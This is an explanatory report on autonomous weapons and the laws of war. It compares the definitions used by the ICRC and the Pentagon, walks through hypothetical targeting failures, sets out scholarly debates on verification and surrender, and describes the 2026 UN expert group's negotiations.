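# Military AI, the laws of war and accidental firing

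## Autonomous weapons, the laws of war and accidental firing

An autonomous weapon system, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some have been in service for decades, such as the radar-directed guns on many warships that can open fire on an incoming missile by themselves. Armed forces now also use software, increasingly based on machine learning, to find targets, rank them and recommend attacks to officers. International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the laws of war, governs how states and armed groups fight. It applies to all of these tools, although its main treaties are older than nearly all of the software. Critics fear that commanders cannot use some of these systems lawfully, and that a system will fire at the wrong thing and another state will respond with force.

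The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, KJZZ reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned ten officials, each from a different project. These ten projects included tools that identify targets automatically. Six of the officials said their teams had identified risks in using their system in the field. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment.

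### Weapons that choose, weapons that follow, software that advises

The two dominant definitions of autonomous weapons come from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and interprets the laws of war, and from the US Department of Defense.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. In the ICRC's account, a person switches the weapon on, and its sensors then measure something in the surroundings (heat, shape, speed, weight, a radar signal). The weapon strikes when the measurements match a "target profile", such as the infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle, without anyone choosing the particular vehicle. A ship's close-in gun works this way in its automatic mode. Radar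 tracks whatever is flying at the ship, and the gun fires if the track looks like a missile, though a sailor watches and can stop it.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, has almost the same definition. It adds a subtype, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which includes the ship's gun. The operator of such a weapon can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

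The same directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The standard example is a "fire and forget" missile. A pilot chooses one enemy ship and launches the missile, which then steers itself to the target. The weapon is semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the target, however sophisticated the missile is. An operator can also select a particular formation of tanks, which counts as a specific group. "Any tank of this model" is not a specific group, so a weapon sent out to find one would be autonomous.

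A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or checks targets but does not fire at them. People decide whether to attack. A typical example is a program that sifts drone video and intercepted calls and gives a targeting officer a list of suggested buildings. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes such software. The US directive covers only weapon systems, so it also seems to exclude a free-standing target-listing program, but it does cover software inside a weapon that points out or prioritises targets for the operator.

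The boundaries between these categories are unclear. The ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons, while the Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive. The same hardware can also fall into different categories depending on how it is used. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can find and track targets and, in principle, carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed it with an operator in a supervising role, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack, which makes it a semi-autonomous weapon in practice.

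A government can also avoid the issue by defining "autonomous" narrowly. In 2017, according to Lundgren and Wood's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". This allowed it to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and wanted none. It has since softened the definition. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reported that international forums had not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. By November, according to Lundgren and Wood, the United Nations expert group on the subject had settled on one, which is close to the American wording but covers only systems capable of causing loss of life. The American wording may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department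 90 days from June to update the directive, and no new text seems to have become public.

None of these definitions requires artificial intelligence. A landmine can be as simple as a pressure plate and an explosive charge, and Lundgren and Wood note that the common definition includes purely mechanical devices. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars without an operator's help since the early 1990s. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes an official who, when the Pentagon revised its directive, expected that some future autonomous weapons would still not use AI. Others will depend on it. The Russian V2U drone, which appeared in February 2025 and which Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous, reportedly uses AI for the entire attack, from perceiving a target to striking it.

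Engineers can trace why an older gun fired by reading the rules in its fire-control program, but a machine-learning classifier has no such list of rules. It relies on patterns learned from training images and may make errors when the battlefield looks different from those images, a problem engineers call distribution shift. A good safety record for older guns is therefore weak evidence that weapons using machine-learning classifiers are safe.

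Militaries currently use autonomous weapons in fairly narrow ways. According to the ICRC, they generally aim them only at military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons stay fixed in one place, and almost all have a human supervisor. Mines are a long-standing exception and are known for harming civilians. The ICRC worries that the other limits are eroding as armed forces invest in swarms, offensive drones that loiter over an area, and AI for targeting. US policy alone will not stop this. The Congressional Research Service points out that, contrary to a number of news reports, the policy does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which need not mean manual control.

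### The rules in plain words

Most of the relevant law is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty on international armed conflicts. States adopted it on 8 June 1977, and it came into force on 7 December 1978 (ICRC, *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*). Six of its rules come up often in arguments about autonomous weapons. The third column of the table gives the matching rule in the ICRC's study of customary law, which is law that arises when states consistently follow a practice and believe they are legally bound to do so.

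| Rule | Protocol I | Customary rule | What it demands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinction | Art. 48 | 1 and 7 | Attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. |
| Ban on indiscriminate attacks | Art. 51(4) | 11–13 | Do not attack without a specific military target, or with a weapon that you cannot aim at one or whose effects you cannot limit. |
| Proportionality | Art. 51(5)(b) | 14 | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage you anticipate. |
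| Precautions in attack | Art. 57 | 15–21 | Do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. |
| Protection of those hors de combat | Art. 41 | 47 | Do not attack people who are out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. |
| Legal weapons review | Art. 36 | none cited | Before adopting a new weapon, determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. |

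Several of these depend on the term "military objective", which Article 52 defines with a two-part test. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank nearly always passes. A civilian lorry that the army has borrowed to move soldiers passes only while it is moving them. People change status even faster. A soldier who clearly surrenders is protected immediately, and a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection for as long as they do so. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol presumes that they are. A strike that was lawful when it was decided on can therefore be unlawful by the time the weapon explodes, which causes much of the trouble with autonomous weapons.

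"Attack" in the Protocol covers violence in defence as well as offence, so the ship's gun must satisfy the same rules as a bomber. Proportionality depends on the harm and the advantage that the attacker could expect beforehand, whatever the eventual death toll.

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. Important exceptions include the United States, Iran and Pakistan, which signed but never ratified, and Israel, India and Turkey, which did not sign. Customary law covers most of this gap because it binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. It has its own rules on distinction, indiscriminate attacks, proportionality, precautions and the protection of those hors de combat. Lawyers disagree about whether it also requires weapons review, but the United States conducts reviews anyway. Under the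 Department of Defense directive, an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval must pass a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before it is fielded. The next section covers the dispute over how much the rules require of a person who activates an autonomous weapon.

### One attack, from sensor to explosion

Suppose a brigade is hunting a truck-mounted rocket launcher. Each failure in this hypothetical case is of a familiar kind.

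Targeting data can be precise but out of date. Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher in a farmyard at night, and target-listing software adds the farmyard to the next morning's list. The crew then drives the launcher away and the farmer's family comes home. The listed coordinates are still accurate to the metre, but the launcher is no longer there. Delay can also make it unclear what a human's choice of target covers, even when the target was well chosen. Just Security describes a swarm of drones on its way to a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have since scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the swarm may search for them individually or whether the human choice of target lapsed when the formation broke up.

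Next, a drone flies over to look. Smoke, darkness or a bad angle may obscure the picture. The enemy may also use camouflage, or set up a dummy launcher that can mislead even when the picture is clear.

Software then compares the picture with what it has learned about launchers. The farmer's own truck is in the yard with a load of irrigation pipes, and the program labels it a launcher. This is a false positive, a harmless or protected object that a system labels as a target. The ICRC gives a similar example, in which the trucks of fleeing civilians could easily trigger a weapon meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have converted. Even without a malfunction, the system will hit the wrong things if somebody wrote the target profile too broadly.

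An operator sees the label as a coloured box on a screen. The operator has perhaps half a minute to review it, with other boxes waiting, and accepts it. A missile is then launched at the farm. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias, and psychologists have studied it in experiments.

Now suppose children walk into the yard while the drone is still observing it. The operator sees them and sends an order to abort, but enemy jamming has cut the link. Article 57 obliges the attacker to do everything feasible to cancel the attack, but little is feasible without a link. Some munitions are designed to continue an attack in this situation. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data connection.

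Finally, the missile can fail mechanically. A stuck fin can make it hit the house next door, or the fuse can detonate it too early. A fault in the firing circuit could also launch the missile before anyone has approved anything.

If five such steps each go right 99 times in 100 and fail independently, the whole chain goes right about 95 times in 100 (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951). Real failures are not independent. A poor picture makes a wrong label more likely, and a high-confidence label makes a careless approval more likely, though an alert operator can catch mistakes from earlier in the chain. The enemy also has good reason to look for the weakest step. The Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and sabotage of the supply chain among the causes of weapon "failure", along with human error and software bugs. The ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war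 than in peacetime.

With a fully autonomous weapon, the person acts first, by activating it, and the weapon then senses, labels and strikes. According to the ICRC, users do not choose, and probably will not know, which object will set off a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. They have to judge in advance every strike that might happen anywhere in the area while the weapon is on. No operator checks what the weapon has labelled unless it has a supervisor, who has to notice an error in time to stop the strike.

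### Two kinds of accidental firing

Accidental firing here means a use of force that those responsible did not intend. It comes in two forms. In an unintended discharge, a weapon fires when nobody meant it to, as with the faulty circuit above. In a mistaken engagement, a person or an automated system wrongly identifies something as a lawful target and attacks it, as with the farmer's truck. The missile with the stuck fin is closer to an ordinary miss than to either form, since someone meant to fire it and, in another version of the story, the target might have been real.

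Unintended discharges and mistaken engagements should be kept distinct because they have different remedies. Safety catches, interlocks and careful wiring prevent unintended discharges, but they do not help a crew that is wrongly sure it sees an enemy aircraft. That crew needs better identification, more time, or a reason to doubt its screen. The distinction still holds for autonomous weapons, though it can be harder to see. If a mine, a very simple autonomous weapon, kills a shepherd, it has worked as designed and someone laid it on purpose, so the death is a mistaken engagement.

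The Pentagon's term "unintended engagement" covers both force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets and collateral damage beyond what the law, the orders and the commander's intent allow. The Pentagon asks for such events to be kept to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", rather than to zero, and adds that this does not mean never engaging. There is a real argument for that, because a ship's gun that avoids mistakes by hardly ever firing will one day let a missile through. But it leaves open what rate of error is acceptable and who decides.

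### When an error breaks the law, and when it brings retaliation

Errors breach the laws of war less often than the harm they cause might suggest. Commanders must do what is practicable to check a target, and must decide on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An officer who did that, and destroyed a house in the honest and reasonable belief that it was a command post, may have broken no rule. Conversely, on the ICRC's reading, someone who activates an autonomous weapon without knowing what besides enemy vehicles could trigger it has launched an indiscriminate attack, even if only enemy vehicles happen to drive past. When a weapon discharges unintentionally, nobody has decided to attack, so the legal questions are mostly about earlier decisions on testing, maintenance and review.

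An accidental strike can provoke retaliation whether or not it was lawful. The government that was hit cannot see the weapon's software logs. It sees wreckage and casualties, hears the other side call the strike an accident, and must decide whether to believe that and whether to strike back regardless. A lawful mistake that kills a rival's sailors during a crisis might provoke a missile strike, while a plainly unlawful one that kills an ally's soldiers might lead to an apology and an inquiry. Strategists call it inadvertent escalation when a conflict widens because of acts that nobody meant to have that effect. A missile launched by accident in peacetime could start an armed conflict, even though the laws of war may not apply to the launch because they govern armed conflict.

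No single kind of evidence settles either question. Legal analysis can establish what the rules require, but not how often anyone meets them. Formal models break a judgement such as proportionality into explicit steps, and their results are only as good as the values put into them. Statistical methods can show how many faultless trials are needed to support a claim about a weapon's error rate, provided that the war resembles the trials. Laboratory tests and military trials measure the error rates themselves, usually without a real enemy trying to fool the sensor. Experiments on operators measure how often people follow bad advice from a machine, but under conditions where mistakes kill no one. Accident investigations are far more detailed, but they cover only disasters that were investigated and published, and many concern older systems without machine learning. Recent wars show the new software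 in real use, though secrecy and propaganda obscure the evidence. On retaliation, past crises show what governments actually did, but there are few cases. Wargames, surveys and simulations can produce as many cases as researchers like and vary one detail at a time, but the players do not face the consequences of a real war.

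## What the law requires before a target is attacked

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, anyone who plans an attack or decides on one must take every feasible step to check that the target is a military objective. With an ordinary missile, an officer checks a particular building or ship and then fires. An autonomous weapon finds its target after someone switches it on, so lawyers have to explain how a person can check the target before the weapon has found it. They argue from treaty texts, drafting records, court judgments and military manuals, which rule out some readings of the duty but leave at least three serious ones.

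### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

IHL contains two prohibitions that are easy to confuse. One bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which are those that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The other bans indiscriminate attacks, which people can carry out with lawful weapons. A soldier who sprays a crowded market with rifle fire in the hope of hitting one enemy is making an indiscriminate attack with a lawful weapon. No commander may use an autonomous weapon anywhere if it falls under the first ban, but if only the second applies, using it might be unlawful in a town and lawful at sea.

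The ICRC says a weapon passes the first test only if it can be used lawfully in all its normal or expected circumstances. It expects some autonomous weapons to fail this test. One kind is so opaque that its user cannot understand, predict or explain what it will strike, which the ICRC compares to firing blind. Another uses machine learning that can change the weapon's behaviour after the attack has begun. The ICRC also worries about complex swarms, because a commander could predict their collective behaviour only as probabilities.

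Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war at Hamburg University of Technology, argues for a lower standard in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026). He argues that a weapon only has to be predictable enough for a particular mission, so a less predictable weapon can lawfully be used on fewer missions. This seems right for a classifier that engineers stop training before deployment, because they can measure how often it errs even if they cannot explain each error. The ICRC has a stronger case against a weapon that keeps learning in the field, because earlier tests no longer describe how it behaves.

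### The ICRC: judge every strike before activation

The ICRC reasons that the law is addressed to people, so people must make the legal judgements. Since nobody has to intervene once the weapon is on, they must make those judgements before activating it and cover every possible strike. To fit this into the Protocol, the ICRC treats each engagement of a person or object as a separate attack that begins when the weapon is activated. It finds a precedent in the treaty rules on mines, where several duties that normally apply to attacks apply when somebody lays the mine.

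Nobody could make such a judgement about a weapon that moves around a city for a week. The ICRC therefore wants limits on how long a weapon operates, over what area and how many times it may strike, and wants it used only where there are no civilians. It also wants targets limited to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars, because their legal status rarely changes between activation and strike. A hotel, by contrast, becomes a military objective if troops are staying there, and a sensor profile can describe the building but not its occupants.

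The ICRC thinks people are even harder to identify as lawful targets. For example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war remains protected if he wants to sell them for private gain, but loses that protection during the theft if he is taking them to help the enemy. A camera would record the same thing in both cases. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. It is asking states for a new treaty that would forbid every such use, but it does not say that existing law already does so.

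### Wood: the law governs uses

Wood thinks much of this argument is about the wrong thing. IHL imposes duties on the people fighting, and a rifle or a bomb has never been able to tell a soldier from a civilian. A commander should therefore ask whether a particular weapon may be used in a particular place, given its limitations.

According to Wood, machines will often be able to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones in wars between regular armies. Much of the fighting is aimed at equipment, so distinction mainly means recognising an object as a tank, a jet or a bunker. Radar, acoustic sensors and thermal cameras can help. Wood also says machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform.

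Telling fighters from civilians is harder in civil wars, because fighters may dress like everyone else and civilians may carry guns for protection. Wood argues that human soldiers cannot tell them apart either until someone starts fighting, so both soldiers and machines should hold fire until then. A lookout, or someone phoning in coordinates for a mortar, may be taking a direct part in hostilities without doing anything a camera would detect. Wood says a cautious program would treat such people as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. It would therefore miss some lawful targets.

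The ICRC could accept much of this, at least for equipment. It and Wood disagree over a hypothetical case in which an enemy command centre stands in a city, usually with between five and ten civilians inside. Wood stipulates that the centre's military importance would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. (The next section covers how such numbers are reached.) The attacker can drop a precision bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, or send in an armed autonomous quadcopter. The drone should kill all the soldiers and between three and five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that the attacker may use the drone, and must choose it over the bomb, because it would kill fewer civilians.

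One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaners incidentally, whereas the drone picks them out and shoots them. Wood replies that only people carry out attacks, so the commander is attacking the command centre in both cases. The drone is executing a process, much as a shell follows its trajectory.

That reply works only if the whole raid counts as one attack. On the ICRC's reading, each engagement is a separate attack, so the commander has launched several attacks on cleaners, knowing that this would probably happen. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" but does not specify where one ends and the next begins, and the ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this. Wood's example is still a problem for its critics, because a rule that forbids the drone and permits the bomb would lead to more civilian deaths.

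### Sari: verification has four parts

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Aurel Sari (2026), a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, divides the duty of verification into four components. The first two are gathering information about a possible target and assessing how reliable that information is. The third, which Sari calls legal characterisation, is deciding whether the target is a military objective in law. The fourth, individuation, is confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the earlier work was about.

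In a planned NATO air campaign, analysts compile a folder on the target, other staff check the quality of the intelligence, and a validation review considers whether the target is lawful. The crew then positively identifies the target just before releasing the weapon. Validation alone is not enough, because it may happen weeks before the attack and assesses the target as described in the folder. The British military manual gives the example of a headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit has moved out.

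The difficulty with autonomous weapons lies in identifying individual targets. Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari takes to mean particular people and objects. An operator may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the shape on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. In support, Sari cites the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general. The appeals judges refused to assess the lawfulness of attacks by the character of the zone where they took place, and looked instead at who had been targeted in specific incidents. When an operator activates an autonomous weapon, there is not yet a particular object to classify, so Sari concludes that nobody can complete the Article 57 duty at that point and that part of it falls to the machine.

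How much the machine does depends on the weapon. Sari examines two configurations modelled on real Israeli weapons. The first is the Harpy, the radar-hunting drone, which circles over a set area, compares radar emissions with a stored library and dives at the source when it finds a match. If the radar goes silent, the drone breaks off the attack. The second is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that recognises targets in camera images. According to its manufacturer, the pilot chooses a target type and allocates a target to each weapon. Sari imagines a freer use, in which the weapon searches an area for air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown.

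| Part of the duty | Radar hunter, based on the Harpy | Image-matching weapon, based on the SPICE-250 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information gathering | People compile the library of radar signatures. The weapon senses emissions in its area. | People approve profiles of several target types. The weapon searches the area and detects candidates. |
| Reliability assessment | People set the confidence required. The weapon checks each match against it. | People set the confidence required. The weapon checks each match, using learned visual features. |
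| Legal characterisation | People do this before launch. | People do this before launch, but the line blurs if the weapon adjusts its own profiles or thresholds. |
| Individuation | The weapon confirms that an emitter is a hostile radar and strikes at once. | The weapon classifies objects, ranks them, divides its attack among them and tracks each choice until impact. |

Identifying a target is easier for the radar-homing weapon, because a hostile radar's signal is the feature that defines that category of target. A match therefore comes close to answering the legal question, although Wood notes that such weapons can also home in on a civilian station. The image-matching weapon relies on visual features that are only correlated with being a self-propelled gun, so its identifications are only as reliable as that correlation.

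Sari argues that if people must make every legal judgement before activation, and one necessary judgement cannot be made by then, every autonomous weapon is unlawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari therefore thinks the ICRC should drop the claim that machines may never make legal assessments, and should ask whether a machine can do its part of the assessment well enough. If people could feasibly check a target and would do it better than a machine, the duty to do "everything feasible" requires them to, other things being equal. But Sari accepts that a human check might sometimes slow an attack so much that the attack lost its military value. The law would then allow a sufficiently capable machine to perform all four parts, as long as the benefit outweighed the likely humanitarian harm.

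Sari slightly overstates the dilemma. A judgement about every possible target includes whichever one the weapon eventually finds. If a navy has good grounds for believing that only enemy submarines could trigger a weapon in a certain stretch of sea, it has arguably verified the submarine that gets hit, without knowing which one it will be. This reasoning applies only where the attacker knows the area extremely well, which helps to explain why the ICRC wants such narrow limits. Sari is right that in a town or on a shifting front line, no judgement made at activation can complete the verification.

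Sari's argument also applies to the other precautions. An attacker cannot estimate the civilian harm from a strike without knowing what the weapon will hit and where, so this assessment too must wait until the weapon has found a potential target. Sari sees three ways to make the assessment at that stage or avoid the need for it. The weapon can send its data back to a person, which takes time. It can make the assessment itself, though Sari thinks current AI is not sophisticated enough. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a possible risk to civilians. This is the least technically demanding option, but it would rule out many attacks.

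### An anti-armour weapon near a building site

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to look for tanks in an area where a road crew is using excavators and bulldozers. Some anti-tank weapons detect vehicles by sound or ground vibrations, and Wood notes that such weapons may mistake construction or farm machinery for a target.

The ICRC considers a nearly identical case, a weapon set to attack troop carriers. If civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it, activating it is an indiscriminate attack. Restricting the weapon to objects that are military by nature does not help here, because a tank is already such an object and an excavator looks like a tank to this sensor. Limits on area, time and the presence of civilians would help.

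Wood thinks the same attack could be lawful if destroying the tanks were critical to the campaign, no more discriminate weapon were available, and the risk to the road crew did not outweigh the military gain. Sari does not discuss excavators, but the four-part scheme places the difficulty in identifying the object. People have correctly decided that tanks are lawful targets, but they rely on the machine to identify whether this object is one.

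To make the disagreement more exact, suppose the weapon attacks 95 per cent of the tanks it encounters and 5 per cent of the construction vehicles.

| Vehicles in the area | Expected strikes on tanks | Expected strikes on construction vehicles | Share of strikes that hit tanks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 tanks, 4 construction vehicles | 19 | 0.2 | 99% |
| 1 tank, 40 construction vehicles | 0.95 | 2 | 32% |

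The weapon is the same in both rows, which supports Wood's claim that lawfulness depends on how a weapon is used. Hardly anyone would defend the second deployment, so the first is the better test of the two positions. Almost every strike would hit a tank, but there is about a 19 per cent chance that at least one construction vehicle is hit (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185, if the errors are independent). The ICRC's wording, that civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected" to trigger strikes, does not settle whether 19 per cent is enough. Wood would weigh that risk against the value of destroying the tanks.

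A commander can often avoid the dilemma by finding out when the road crew goes home, shrinking the search area, or having an operator look at each target before the weapon strikes. If any of these steps is feasible and would reduce the danger, Article 57 requires it, and none of the three positions contradicts this.

### A soldier who surrenders after launch

Suppose the weapon is a drone that hunts soldiers in a trench, and ten minutes after launch one of them drops his rifle and raises his hands. Article 41 of the Protocol protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". The protection applies whether the attacker recognises that a person is hors de combat or only should recognise it.

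The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised the problem of recognising surrender in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), which the ICRC cites in arguing that a machine cannot reliably interpret context or ambiguous gestures. A soldier putting down a weapon may move much like one about to shoulder it. Governments also interpret some signals differently. The United States and Canada, among others, treat a white flag as a request to talk, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender.

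Wood argues that soldiers who want to surrender have to make that intention clear, and that the law does not require anyone to read their minds. There are widely recognised ways to signal surrender, such as laying down arms and raising both hands. Wood says that machines can recognise such patterns and that some existing systems can already do this.

This is a fair reply to the claim that recognising surrender requires insight into another person's thoughts, but it does not help with a drone that tracks body heat and cannot recognise gestures. For such weapons, Wood argues instead that what an attacker should recognise depends on the information available, so the law expects less of a pilot making a fast strafing run than of an infantryman clearing the trench. A commander might therefore be allowed to use a very limited machine on some missions.

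According to the ICRC, using an autonomous weapon does not excuse a failure to take precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. Otherwise, an attacker could reduce its duties by choosing a weapon that detects less. If a remotely piloted drone could do the same job and its operator would see the raised hands, the law may require the attacker to use the drone instead.

The comparison with older weapons is also less convincing when a weapon may attack long after launch. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, but it lands soon after firing. A loitering weapon can search for hours (two and a half, in one account of the Harpy that Sari cites), and over such a period its user should expect some soldiers to surrender. The ICRC adds that releasing large numbers of anti-personnel weapons that cannot recognise surrender might breach the ban on fighting on the basis that there will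 be no survivors.

Sari says little about surrender, but his account also supports caution. Verification includes checking that the Protocol does not prohibit an attack on this particular person, and the duty lasts until the engagement begins. If the machine cannot make that check, a person with a working link to it has to, or the commander has to use the weapon somewhere else. Limiting autonomous weapons to attacking vehicles would make the problem much smaller but would not remove it, since tank crews surrender too, as Wood acknowledges. Overall, the ICRC has the stronger argument about surrender, at least for weapons that cannot recognise it and that stay in the air for long.

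### Honest mistakes and the missing error rate

The law judges commanders by what they could reasonably have known when they acted, a standard that lawyers call the Rendulic rule. It is named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark during a retreat in 1944, expecting Soviet forces to pursue. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried him in the Hostages Case. The judges accepted that, in hindsight, the destruction had not been necessary, but they acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly judged it necessary on the facts as they appeared to him at the time.

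The states that drafted the Protocol took a similar approach to verification. One proposal would have required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military objectives. Britain objected that this would create an unrealistic absolute obligation, and the conference settled on a duty to do everything feasible. Sari describes this as an obligation of conduct and not of result, which means an attacker can fulfil it and still hit the wrong building.

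An attacker's belief that a target is military must be reasonable as well as honest. In the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, the appeals judges asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that an object was contributing to military action. In another case, about the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the defence suggested that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The trial judges found no credible intelligence to support this.

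A machine has no beliefs, so a court would have to ask what the person who activated it knew or should have found out. A commander who had sound test results, checked the area and hit an excavator that nobody could have known about may have broken no rule. But a commander who sent the weapon to a building site knowing that it attacks one construction vehicle in twenty could not call the result an unforeseen mistake. That commander would have to justify the attack by the precautions taken and how they weighed the harm to civilians.

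The law does not specify how often a weapon may be wrong, and governments have not agreed on how sure a human attacker has to be. Sari collects several standards. The British manual gives a target the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial". Norway requires that a target be more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief, which excludes "mere speculation". The strictest standard is in the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which requires an attacker with even slight doubt to seek more information. Many lawyers reject that as unrealistic in war.

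Sari agrees with scholars who think that the search for a fixed threshold is misconceived. How sure an attacker needs to be depends on what the attack would achieve and how bad a mistake would be. A ship's crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile cannot wait for the certainty that a planner should have before bombing an apartment block. An error rate measured on a test range also cannot settle whether a use is lawful unless someone knows what is in the area. In the building-site example, the same weapon would pass comfortably in the first deployment but would fail even Norway's test in the second, where only 32 per cent of strikes would hit a tank. Engineers therefore have no single number to design to, and much depends on the judgement of commanders and of the lawyers who review weapons.

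### What states have agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that regulates particular weapons through separate protocols. In 2023 its parties told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", as the United Nations (2025) records, while leaving open what kind of instrument it would be. The group met for thirty days over three years. It worked under the principle that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", in the words of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), one of its drafts. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

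The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The consensus covered 128 states, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He said the elements include a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons and an affirmation that IHL applies to them, with related prohibitions and regulations. The elements also require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and they cover risk reduction throughout a weapon's life, responsibility and accountability.

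Agreement on human judgement does not settle the dispute between the ICRC and Sari. A June draft of the elements, quoted by Sari, called for human judgement and control but said this need not mean constant direct control. It also included the phrase "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that this phrase could require a person to make every legal assessment, or only to answer for assessments that a machine helps to make. Some delegations had complained that the whole notion was too vague and did not reflect an existing legal rule.

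The group also dropped a good deal to reach consensus. Austria told the United Nations meeting that important paragraphs had disappeared and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. France's list of missing subjects included legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Just before the final session, the ICRC (2026) had called for a ban on weapons that target people and for limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. The chair listed neither proposal among the agreed elements.

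Supporters of a treaty argue that general rules leave too much open. The ICRC says that states disagree about what existing law requires of autonomous weapons, and that specific rules would give developers and commanders clarity. In the building-site case, careful readers of the same articles do reach different answers. The ICRC also argues that bans work best before armies come to depend on a weapon. States prohibited blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had fielded them. They restricted landmines in 1980 and 1996, and most of them banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. By then the mines were in wide use, and some military powers refused to give them up. By August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty.

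Russia told the United Nations meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It holds that IHL already applies in full, that autonomous weapons could make compliance easier, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. IHL does apply in full, but governments can still disagree about what it requires, and leaving each of them to decide would preserve that disagreement.

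The United States responded more favourably to the report but did not call for treaty negotiations. It said that the group had not had enough time to agree on how existing rules apply to the use of these weapons, or on when states should review modified ones. It asked for a mandate lasting several years, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. This position has some merit, because a hastily drafted treaty might repeat the words "human judgement" without defining them. Austria replied that the open questions could be resolved only by negotiations with a clear aim, not by another round of discussion.

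The CCW works by consensus, so a few states can hold up a binding protocol. In March the chair warned that some countries might pursue a separate treaty outside the CCW, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Such a treaty could be stricter, but it might not include the states that build most of the weapons. In September, South Africa, which wants negotiations, and South Korea cautioned against splitting the work between forums.

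The expert group made two recommendations to the Review Conference, a meeting of the CCW's parties scheduled for November 2026. The chair told the United Nations meeting that the group had asked the conference to endorse the elements, without restricting the outcome of later discussions, and to decide by consensus how the group's work should continue. Neither recommendation commits governments to negotiating a binding treaty.

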